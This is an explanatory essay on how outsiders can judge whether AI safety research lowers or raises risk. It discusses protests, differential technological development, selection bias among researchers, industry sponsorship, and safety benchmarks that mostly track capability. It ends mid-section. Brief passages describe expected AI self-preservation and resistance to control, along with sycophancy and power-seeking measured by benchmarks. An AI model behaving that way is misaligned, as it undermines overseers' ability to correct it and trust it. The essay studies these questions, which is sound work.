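# Telling beneficial from reckless research when every researcher claims to be helping

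## What makes research helpful, harmful or reckless

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety research is work that researchers present as lowering the chance or severity of harm from AI systems. Universities and non-profit institutes do some of it, and much of the rest takes place inside the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The harms range from fraud and cyberattacks to a loss of human control over AI and, at the extreme, human extinction. Researchers disagree about which projects make these harms less likely and which make them more likely. This is a problem for outsiders, who must judge a research programme without doing the work or having full access to it. They include funders, regulators, journalists, voters and scientists from other fields.

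Anthropic and the protesters who march on its offices have similar worries about AI, but they disagree about whether companies should keep developing it for now. In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, Anthropic wrote that the impact of AI might be comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, that it could begin within a decade, and that the founders were not confident it would go well. They gave this as their reason for starting the company, which builds frontier models. On 17 September 2026, dozens of protesters walked from OpenAI's headquarters to Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. According to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026), the organisers wanted a pause in development until stronger safeguards and international rules exist, and the marchers called on employees of both companies to quit. At an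 earlier march, in March, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher who organises the group Stop the AI Race, had argued that AI that automates AI research and improves itself could end in human extinction. He added, as quoted in Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*, that the heads of the laboratories themselves call the risk real.

### Intention, effect and conduct

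People who say that research "helps" may mean that the researchers intend to do good, that the work has good effects, or that the researchers acted reasonably given what they knew. One of these can be true when another is false, and people often switch between them in the middle of an argument.

Of the things that make research helpful, harmful or reckless, intentions are the easiest to state and the weakest guide to the others. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, recounts in a book chapter on steering technology that Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible (Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*). Maxim, who may well have been sincere, replied that it would make war impossible.

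The effect of research is the difference between what happens with the work and what would have happened without it, which economists and philosophers call a counterfactual effect. Research is helpful if it makes the risk lower than it would otherwise have been, and harmful if it makes the risk higher. This doesn't depend on the researcher's motive or on how things finally turn out. Work that cuts the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1% has helped, even if the disaster then happens.

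"Reckless" describes conduct. Research is reckless when the people doing it take a serious risk that they know of, or should know of, without adequate reason or precaution. *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices* (Thubron, 2025) quotes Guido Reichstadter, a campaigner who went on hunger strike outside Anthropic in September 2025, calling on the company to stop its "reckless actions". During the same strike, he told Futurism that the AI companies were "consciously endangering" his life and everyone else's. His charge is partly that the companies know of the danger, which Anthropic can hardly deny, since it named the danger as a reason for its founding. The remaining dispute is whether the company's reasons are good enough and its precautions sufficient.

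An outsider who judges researchers by their results may blame people who acted responsibly and excuse people who were reckless. In the 1960s Pyotr Ufimtsev worked in the Soviet Union on surfaces that do not reflect radar. As Sandberg tells it, Ufimtsev heard that the work had no significant military or economic value, and the military censors saw no reason to keep it out of the open literature. American engineers translated his book and used it in the stealth bomber project. This was a bad result for the Soviet government, but it is hard to call Ufimtsev reckless when the people whose job was to spot the danger had looked and found none. Now suppose that a laboratory trains a model to break into computer networks and carelessly leaves the test machine connected to the internet. Even if nothing goes wrong and the experiment leads to a better defence, the research was reckless.

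Much therefore depends on what researchers could have foreseen. Sandberg thinks risks are easier to anticipate when they come from a defining feature of the technology, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. His example of a risk from a defining feature is gain-of-function research, which gives an organism (usually a virus) a new or stronger ability. If an experiment makes a dangerous pathogen easier to transmit, nobody involved can credibly claim to be surprised that an accident would be serious, whereas Ufimtsev could claim surprise with some justification.

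### Capabilities, safety research and dual use

"Capabilities" are what an AI system can do, whether the use is good or bad. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) describe general capabilities by example: accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems, and sound sequences of decisions in typical environments. They argue that greater capability has a mixed effect on safety, because a more intelligent model can avoid failures that a weaker one would not, but can also do more damage if someone directs it maliciously or loses control of it. Work is called "safety research" because of its purpose, whether or not it succeeds.

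Many research findings can both protect people and endanger them. Such research is called "dual use", an old term from export control for goods with civilian and military uses. In AI, improving a single property of a model can often have both effects. Hendrycks and Mazeika split the goal of making models truthful into accuracy, calibration (how well the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right) and honesty. Raising accuracy makes a model more capable in general, so they advise researchers who want a clear gain in safety to work on calibration and honesty instead. Planning over longer periods lets a system reach harder goals, but it could also make the system more prudent about steps it cannot undo. Because of this overlap, they ask researchers to show that safety has improved relative to general ability, which is difficult to measure.

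The answer also depends on the scale of what is being judged. For single papers, Hendrycks and Mazeika drew up a worksheet on which authors analyse how their own work bears on catastrophic risk. They do not ask every paper to prove that it directly prevents some failure, because accidents in complex systems also have diffuse causes, such as a weak safety culture, expensive safety features or pressure from competitors. A paper on detecting anomalies, for example, may prevent no particular accident but still make monitoring cheap enough for companies to adopt. An outsider who looks only for direct links will undervalue such a paper, though accepting any indirect story would leave no grounds for rejecting one.

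A funder can judge a research programme more easily than a single paper, because most papers change little on their own. After some years, the funder can ask whether developers use anything the programme produced, and whether they use it to make models safer or mainly to make them better products.

Besides publishing research, a laboratory trains and sells models, hires people away from other work and gives rivals a reason to hurry, so every one of its safety papers might lower the risk while the company as a whole raises it. The reverse is possible too. One critical essay, *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, judges the company as a whole. Its author skips the company's technical safety agendas because, in the author's view, no safety progress there was groundbreaking enough to justify the speed-up that its researchers caused. The author admits to leaving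 out the researchers' other positive contributions, says that this feels unfair, and tells people who joined later that the essay is probably not about their work. The verdict depends on a very low estimate of the safety research, so a reader who values that research more could accept every fact in the essay and reach the opposite conclusion.

Campaigns need the same care, since their demands differ. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* explains that PauseAI calls for a temporary pause. Stop AI, which Reichstadter co-founded, wants a permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. Stop the AI Race makes a narrower demand, quoted in Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026), that the head of every major laboratory publicly commit to pausing if every other major laboratory credibly does the same. This conditional commitment could be a good idea even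 if a permanent ban would be a mistake.

### Differential technological development

The best-known proposal for deciding which research to favour is differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *Existential Risks* (2002). It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. Bostrom argued that it is probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because no ban will be completely effective, and with some technologies a single breach could be fatal. However, people have some control over how fast technologies develop and perhaps over the order in which they arrive. In biology, his proposal would mean promoting vaccines, diagnostics and protective gear while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Advances that help attack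 and defence equally count as neutral, unless a responsible country makes them.

In the same passage Bostrom listed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth having early. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that it could help against other threats, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people would now put work on superintelligence in the protective category. He wonders how far the category follows the fears of the day, since people worried more about nanotechnology in 2002 and worry more about AI now. He also objects that the early arrival of superintelligence would make things worse if it helped the makers of nanoweapons more than the defenders. Still, he is coming to think it plausible that using superintelligence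 for protection may prove essential.

Twenty years after Bostrom's paper, *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) shifted attention from single technologies to how technologies affect one another. It proposed changing the relative timing of technologies to take advantage of interactions that reduce risk. A safety technology, such as carbon capture at a power station, modifies the risky one. A defensive technology reduces the harm without changing the risky one, and a substitute, such as solar power in place of coal, provides the same benefit with less danger. Applying the principle requires foreseeing a technology's effects and being able to alter its timing, both of which the paper found "sometimes viable".

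By December 2023, Sandbrink and colleagues had revised their abstract to make a more modest claim. They had called the idea a principle of responsible innovation, and now described it as one lens for generating policy options, which governments should then weigh more broadly. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renamed the approach and kept both conditions.

Foreseeing the effects is the harder condition. Nielsen lists technologies that some informed people consider defensive and others offensive. Many analysts argued that Ronald Reagan's proposed shield against long-range missiles, though it looked defensive, would make an American first strike more likely because the United States would have less to fear from retaliation. Bostrom has warned against forms of geoengineering that would let individuals alter the climate on their own, while others see geoengineering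 as a possible remedy for climate change. Nielsen reports that people on both sides tend to deny that such cases are ambiguous and call their own answer obvious. He recommends that independent people with different backgrounds regularly reassess such technologies.

Sandberg accepts that such judgements are often unreliable, but he doesn't think they are hopeless. Solar power is roughly good, and a new long-lived poison in the environment is roughly bad. He thinks the approach works best where a protective technology acts directly on the problem, and worst for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and mixed. AI is a general-purpose technology and so an awkward case, yet Sandberg also calls the approach "very clear" there, in that methods of making powerful AI safe should arrive before powerful AI does. The two statements are compatible because the desired order is clear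 enough, while it remains unclear which of today's projects help achieve it. For example, a technique that makes a model follow its user's instructions more reliably may be a safety method, but it also makes the model easier to sell.

### The quantity an outsider would need

For a single project, the comparison comes down to a short sum:

net risk avoided = b(1 − r) − a·h − m

Here b is the reduction in risk if developers use the result, and r is the chance that someone else would have produced it in time anyway, so b(1 − r) is the part of the benefit due to the project. The number of days by which the project speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities is a, and h is the risk added by each lost day of preparation. The last term, m, is the direct hazard of the work, such as an accident during the experiment or the theft of what it produced. The research is helpful if the total is positive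 and harmful if it is negative.

In an invented example, a project's result would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, but there is an 80% chance that another group would have found it in time. The project's expected benefit is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 points. Its direct hazard adds 0.01 points of risk, and each day it brings dangerous capabilities forward removes a day of preparation and adds another 0.01. The project reduces risk overall only if it brings those capabilities forward by less than 9 days. At 3 days, it lowers risk by 0.10 − 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.06 points. At 28 days, the net benefit is 0.10 − 0.28 − 0.01 = −0.19, so the project raises risk by 0.19 points.

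A disagreement about r can matter just as much. With the other invented values unchanged, the totals in percentage points are:

| Chance that the result would have come in time anyway (r) | Capabilities arrive 3 days sooner | Capabilities arrive 28 days sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.06 | −0.19 |
| 0.5 | +0.21 | −0.04 |
| 0.2 | +0.36 | +0.11 |

Two honest people could agree on what the technique does, how dangerous the experiment is and even the 28 days, and still disagree about whether the research helps, because only one of them thinks a rival group was close behind.

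Nobody observes any of these terms directly. Both r and a depend on what would have happened without the project, and researchers dispute the acceleration even for well-known techniques. To measure b, an outsider would have to know the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. A clean safety record is weak evidence about m if the feared accident is rare. Even the sign of h is debatable. By Bostrom's 2002 reasoning, an earlier superintelligence would shorten the time humanity is exposed to other dangers, so reaching it a day sooner could lower the total risk.

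An outsider can also use the sum to help judge conduct, provided they use the values that were available at the time. If a team could have known only that the acceleration was between 3 and 28 days, it could not have known whether the project would help. Learning the true figure later would not settle whether the team was reckless to go ahead, because that depends on how seriously it looked into the question and what it did to limit the damage, such as withholding details that would speed up others.

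The sum still leaves out a large factor, which is how rival companies and governments respond. A new result may make them hurry, and a pause may give them the lead. Enikos' *Stop The AI Race*, a Greek news report on a protest outside OpenAI, quotes one campaigner, the former software engineer Zack M. Davis, as saying that OpenAI gains the lead if only Anthropic slows down, and China gains it if only the United States does. He wants a treaty for that reason.

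## Why researchers' belief in their own work tells outsiders little

An outsider who cannot measure the terms of that sum learns little by asking the researchers whether their work helps. They know the work best, and nearly all of them will say in good faith that it does. But researchers on a harmful programme would say the same, because most of those who thought it harmful chose to do something else.

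### The people who stayed away

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analysed a similar kind of selection. They imagined several agents who care only about the common good, any of whom could carry out an initiative alone. Each agent estimates the initiative's value with some error and acts if the estimate is positive. A harmful initiative therefore goes ahead if even one agent mistakenly judges it beneficial, which they call the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so and hadn't. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

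The same reasoning applies when people choose a research programme. Let V be the programme's true value, positive if it helps and negative if it harms. Each candidate's estimate is V + d, where d is a random error, and the candidate joins if V + d is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error falls below x, then:

chance that one candidate joins = 1 − F(−V)

chance that at least one of N independent candidates joins = 1 − F(−V)^N

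Suppose that the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. No candidate leans towards optimism or pessimism. If the programme's true value is −1, a candidate joins only when the error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. If the true value is +1, a candidate joins unless the error is below −1, so 84% join. With ten candidates, the two programmes compare as follows:

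| | Harmful programme (V = −1) | Useful programme (V = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given candidate joins | 16% | 84% |
| Chance that at least one of ten joins | 82% | over 99.9% |
| Average number of the ten who join | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Average estimate among those who join | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| Share of those who join who believe that the work helps | 100% | 100% |

If an outsider thinks the two cases equally likely, learning that at least one of the ten sincerely believes in the programme should raise the probability that it is useful from 50% to only 55%. The number who declined is far more informative. If six candidates joined and four declined, the probability rises to 97%, and if four joined and six declined, it falls to 3%.

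Outsiders rarely see this number, since people don't usually publish papers about programmes they decided not to start. Bostrom and colleagues describe a related problem with letting everyone who is able to undertake an initiative vote on it. Some people lack the means only because they judged the initiative a bad idea years earlier and never acquired them, and excluding these people tilts the vote in favour. A poll of the experts on a particular AI technique has the same flaw, because most of them became experts by working on it.

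Strength of belief also seems to carry some information, since the people in the table who join the useful programme think better of it on average. But an outsider could use this only if researchers reported their enthusiasm on a common scale, and they have reasons to exaggerate. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) points to the crowding at machine learning conferences. ICLR, one of the largest, received over 10,000 submissions for 2025 and close to 20,000 for 2026. Authors competing with so many others for attention have a strong incentive to overstate what their work contributes.

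Researchers can correct for the selection themselves. In an auction, the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize, so a sensible bidder offers less than their own estimate. A researcher can likewise ask what the programme is probably worth if everyone else who considered it said no. Bostrom and colleagues calculate this for a case where the true values of initiatives are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Two agents who follow the same rule should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four agents only if it is above 1. An outsider can check for this caution by asking a researcher who else considered the programme and why they turned it down.

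The model fits some decisions better than others. One person can publish a dangerous result, but a large AI project also needs money, computing power and colleagues, so other people have chances to refuse. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, raises a historical objection based on the original paper's concession that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought this was wrong. They answer that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that scholars in the past may have been so deferential that some excess boldness did good. For an outsider, then, a shortage of supporters counts against a programme mainly when many competent people have examined it separately, and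 much less when most of them never looked or merely followed an authority.

### Money and motive

The researchers in the model are unbiased. Real researchers have salaries, reputations and years of effort at stake, which exposes them to motivated reasoning. This is the tendency to accept a welcome conclusion on weaker grounds than an unwelcome one, and people can do it sincerely. In the model, motivated reasoning would shift the average error above zero. With an average error of +0.5, the chance that a candidate joins the harmful programme rises from 16% to 31%, and the chance that at least one of ten joins rises from 82% to 98%.

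The best evidence on money and research findings comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) covers 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturers' studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as the others (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 in every 100 of the other studies reported favourable results, that ratio would mean about 64 in every 100 manufacturer-sponsored studies did. The manufacturers' studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and on conclusions as low.

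Someone who checked only the methods of these studies would probably have missed the difference. The reviewers found that industry studies and other studies were similar in how they allocated patients to treatments, followed them up and selected outcomes to report. The industry studies did better on blinding, which keeps patients and researchers from knowing who receives which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results only 0.83 times as often as in the other studies. That figure comes from only six papers. If it is right, some of the bias enters when researchers interpret their results.

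Companies may also choose to test products they already have reason to expect will work, which would produce some favourable results without bias. Even so, Cochrane's reviewers concluded that an industry bias exists and that the standard checks cannot explain it. AI research is probably subject to similar bias. A claim that a project lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe leaves much more to interpretation than a drug trial, which has patients, a comparison group and an outcome that researchers can count.

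Commercial ties are common in AI research too. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examined 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The share with a corporate-affiliated author rose from 24% among papers from 2008 and 2009 to 55% among those from 2018 and 2019.

*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) hints that industry ties may affect how researchers discuss harm. At ISMIR, a conference on music and computing, 29 papers in 2024 discussed ethical implications in a separate statement, and 13 of them raised copyright infringement. Barnett and colleagues also examined 25 prominent papers on music generation, most of which had a majority of authors from industry. Thirteen of these contained an ethics statement, but only two discussed copyright infringement. Barnett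 and colleagues suspect that companies are wary of even acknowledging the problem, but the two sets of papers differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot establish that this is the reason.

### What researchers wrote when asked about harm

For a long time, machine learning papers seldom mentioned possible harm. Of the 100 papers that Birhane and colleagues read, 98 did not refer to any negative effect, one mentioned the possibility and one discussed it. Pairs of annotators rated 40 of the papers separately and largely agreed. However, 68 of the papers did not mention any social need the work would serve, either. Most authors were making a technical case to other specialists, so their silence about harm is poor evidence that they thought their work was harmless.

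In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement on the work's broader impact, covering both good and bad consequences. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) covers the statements from all 1,898 papers. They averaged 169 words, and half were no longer than 138. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, some with just the words "Not applicable". The conference had allowed this for very theoretical work, and 25% of theory papers opted out, compared with 2% of papers on applications. Industry authors weren't noticeably more evasive. Of papers with only industry authors, 7% opted out, compared with 11% of purely academic ones, although the industry figure represents only eight papers.

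The statements also leaned positive. The average statement contained synonyms of "positive" 4.6 times and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Synonyms of "strength" appeared 1.3 times and synonyms of "limitation" 0.6 times. Word counts are a crude measure, because one sentence about surveillance may matter more than a paragraph about efficiency. Ashurst and colleagues nevertheless saw signs that authors had incentives to play down harm and little reason to engage deeply. They also found authors who took the task seriously. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3.

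Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the same statements in random order. Some covered both benefits and harms, some mentioned harms briefly after a long account of benefits, and some listed only benefits. Others said the consequences were hard to discuss because they depended on how people used the method. The rules may have encouraged bland answers. NeurIPS told authors that it would not reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, but that it might reject papers on ethical grounds. Someone who read both rules had little to gain from describing a serious danger in detail. Nanayakkara and colleagues also cite a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to the conference that year. Most of the 50 had spent less than two hours on the statement.

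NeurIPS dropped the separate statement in 2021 and now asks about societal impact in a checklist. Two papers illustrate the answers it can produce, though they are not a representative sample. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) briefly describes its own analysis and names no impact. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) discusses benefits but no harms, on the grounds that its method is a tool for understanding neural networks. An outsider would want to know whether better understanding makes AI safer or mainly more capable.

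The third is more candid. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) calls its own societal impact negligible, but says that its field has "clear potential negative impacts", which the appendices describe. The field studies ways for models to do more computation while they work on an answer. Both claims may well be true. But if every author in a field can truthfully call their own contribution negligible, those statements will never reveal harm done by the field as a whole.

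When an ethics statement is optional, most authors don't write one. At ISMIR in 2024, authors could add a page on ethics without losing space for other content, and 37 of 133 papers included one. In six of those, the authors reported little more than a review board's approval. Barnett and colleagues found that in the prominent music papers, many authors used the statement to defend their work in advance. The team behind one model, Moûsai, disclosed that it had collected roughly 50,000 songs from Spotify, then used its statement to argue that this was exempt from copyright infringement.

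Even candid authors may leave out what matters to other people. *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (2024) collects ethics statements from natural language processing research and compares the concerns in them with those of laypeople. The concerns differed, and only ten of the statements mentioned unemployment.

### Disagreements that start from different beliefs

Anonymous surveys remove some of the pressure to please reviewers and employers. One such survey, of 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, included a question about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents saw at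 least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

These answers concern AI as a whole. A researcher can put the risk at 10% and still believe their own project reduces it, and every other respondent can believe the same of theirs. The survey therefore shows that worry about AI is common in the field, but not whose work reduces the danger.

Survey results also depend heavily on who takes part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put a version of the same question to people attending an event on the subject at Harvard. Before the event began, their median answer was between 40% and 60%. The slightly different wording and the gap of more than two years may explain some of the difference, but people who choose to attend such an event are also likely to be more worried than the average researcher.

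People also choose careers that fit their beliefs. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and most of the roughly ten safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, so the exact averages mean little, but the gap is still strikingly large.

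Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can simply switch them off if they misbehave. Those in the other cluster see advanced AI as an agent that people may be unable to control, and expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with the ideas of safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation. Field takes this as a reason to explain such ideas better. Learning about them may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about them.

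Because of differences like these, researchers can honestly disagree about a single project. In the earlier sum, a researcher who expects AI to resist control will give a high value to h, the risk added by each lost day of preparation, while one who thinks AI will remain a controllable tool will give it a low value. Further experiments with the technique won't resolve their disagreement unless they also bear on how hard advanced AI will be to control.

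Because researchers share background beliefs, their errors are also often not independent. This weakens the unilateralist's curse in one respect. If all ten candidates in the example made exactly the same error, the harmful programme would attract support only 16% of the time, instead of 82%. But when it did attract support, all ten would join. Their agreement might well reassure an outsider, although it would contain no more information than one person's opinion. The average judgement of a large group tends to be accurate only if its members are individually better than chance and make independent errors. The errors of ten people who trained together and read the same papers may not be independent.

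### When testimony is worth more

Practitioners do know things that outsiders don't, which makes their judgement more reliable. If this knowledge halves the standard deviation of the errors in the original example, to 0.5, the chance that a harmful programme attracts at least one of ten independent candidates falls from 82% to 21%. Their belief is then much better evidence that a programme is useful.

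How much outsiders should trust researchers' judgment of their own work depends on the question. Someone who built a safety technique probably knows how often it fails, what it costs to run and whether colleagues use it. That knowledge helps in judging the project's benefits and direct hazards. It is less useful for estimating whether a rival group would have found the same result in time, or how much the result will speed up everyone else, because those depend on other laboratories, whose plans the researcher may not know. An outsider can therefore accept a researcher's account of a method and still doubt the claim that it makes the world safer.

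Testimony is also more informative when it goes against the speaker's interest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 98% of researchers in useful programmes and 90% in harmful ones say their work helps, while the remaining 2% and 10% say it does harm. A researcher's claim that the work helps then tells an outsider almost nothing, because researchers in useful programmes are only 1.09 times as likely to say so as those in harmful ones. An admission that it does harm is much stronger evidence, because researchers in harmful programmes are five times as likely to make it.

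Bostrom and colleagues describe the case of the nuclear physicist Joseph Rotblat. In 1939 he noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it used, and realised that this might make a bomb possible. At first he vowed to tell nobody. When the war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on such a weapon and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. He had sincerely believed that the work was necessary, but so had many people around him. His later judgement is stronger evidence because it counted against his own earlier choice.

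A speaker's interest isn't always obvious. A company that warns about its own model may also be advertising how powerful the model is, and a safety researcher's funding may depend on other people taking the danger seriously. An outsider learns more when a safety researcher reports that a favoured method has failed, or when an employee describes a danger that the company would prefer to keep quiet. A resignation can make such a statement more credible because the speaker has given up a job.

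Interests do not fully predict what people say. In Field's survey, industry respondents were the most inclined to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, as one might expect of people who build AI for a living. But they also disagreed most strongly that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, with an average rating of 1.86, compared with 2.14 for safety researchers. Only about 18 respondents were from industry, so the difference may be due to chance.

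A specific prediction is useful whatever the researcher's motives are. A researcher who says only that a method makes AI safer gives outsiders little to examine. If the researcher says in advance which failures the method should prevent, and how often, other people can test that prediction.

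## Safety tests that mostly measure general ability

An outsider who doesn't want to rely on the researchers' word can look at test results. In AI the usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking a model's answers, and developers often publish safety benchmark scores with a new model. On many of these benchmarks, a model can score higher just by knowing more and reasoning better, so a rising score doesn't prove that the safety work succeeded. The same gains in knowledge and reasoning would also make the model more useful to someone planning a cyberattack.

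In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how common it is for safety tests to mostly measure general ability. Safetywashing means presenting a gain in general capabilities as a gain in safety, which can happen without anyone lying. Other researchers may accept a paper as safety research because a safety team wrote it. Grant applicants have a reason to describe their work in terms of safety if the funder cares about it, and a company under public pressure has a reason to report whichever safety scores went up.

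### Separating safety from ability

Ren and colleagues began with a table in which each row was a language model and each column was one of 12 capability benchmarks. These covered mathematics, medical questions and common sense, among other things. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns along which the models differ most. This sum, the first principal component, gave each model a single number:

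capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ to z₁₂ are the model's rescaled results on the 12 benchmarks, and w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights. Among 26 chat models, this one number accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the table. In a large set of models, it would have accounted for only about a twelfth if the benchmarks had been unrelated. So models that are good at one of these tests tend to be good at the others, and it makes sense to speak of general ability.

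Next, they ran safety benchmarks on the same models, reversing the scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. For each benchmark, they calculated the Spearman correlation with the capabilities score. This correlation is 100% if the two measures rank the models in the same order, about zero if the rankings are unrelated, and −100% if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Correlation with capabilities score |
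|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
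| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Avoiding prejudiced guesses | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues count any correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%, and the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. A stricter comparison is the correlation between a typical capability benchmark and the capabilities score itself. This is roughly 84%, the square root of 0.708, because the score captures 70.8% of the variance. The top five benchmarks in the table range from 78% to 89%, so they follow general ability about as closely as ordinary capability tests do.

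These scores also rise with the amount of computation used to train a model. Across the 21 chat models for which that amount was known or estimated, it correlated with QuALITY scores at 91.6% and with TruthfulQA scores at 83.1%. A company could therefore raise its TruthfulQA score by using more computation in training.

A benchmark's stated purpose is a poor guide to what it measures. GPQA was designed to provide hard questions for experiments on how people can supervise AI that knows more than they do, but its scores measure how well a model answers science questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a disputed safety technique, trains a model to give answers people rate highly, and MT-Bench tests for much the same thing. People tend to prefer smarter assistants, so smarter models score better.

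Two tests of the same property can also relate very differently to general ability. Capable models do well on ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises what is right, but they did worse on sycophancy tests, which measure how a model behaves when a user wants a particular answer. In image models, researchers use "robustness" for both accuracy on naturally confusing photographs and resistance to deliberately altered images, but the first had a 97.9% correlation with general accuracy and the second had a −41.8% correlation.

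Warnings from a benchmark's creators may not help much. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes a set of questions with enough information for a definite answer, and scores on this set have a 76.8% correlation with general ability. BBQ's creators included the set only for comparison with the ambiguous questions, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported the scores as a safety result. Ren and colleagues estimate that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely measure general ability or training computation.

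### The case of calibration

When testing calibration, the choice of formula alone can turn a safety measure into an ability measure. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% confident. Two common measures of this are the Brier score and the root mean square (RMS) calibration error, both of which are better when lower. Ren and colleagues compared models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and found that performance on the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while performance on RMS calibration error had only a 20.1% correlation. For image models, the correlations were 98.5% and 15.2%.

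The reason is in the arithmetic. Let c be the confidence a model states and p the share of answers at that confidence that are right. Then:

Brier score = average of (c − p)² + average of p(1 − p)

The first part is the square of the RMS calibration error. The second part shrinks as p approaches 1, whatever confidence the model states. Three invented models, each of which always states the same confidence, show the effect:

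| Model | Stated confidence | Answers that are right | (c − p)² | p(1 − p) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| C | 100% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but B has a much better Brier score. Model C assigns 100% confidence to every answer and is wrong one time in ten, yet it still scores better than A.

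A researcher who tries two calibration methods on the same model can reasonably compare them by Brier score, provided that accuracy stays about the same. But when a company compares this year's model with last year's, most of any improvement in the score may come from accuracy, so the company can't reasonably use it to compare the models' calibration.

### Measuring differential progress

To correct for this, an outsider can subtract the safety gain that the extra capability would normally bring. What remains is differential progress:

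differential progress = change in safety score − k × change in capability

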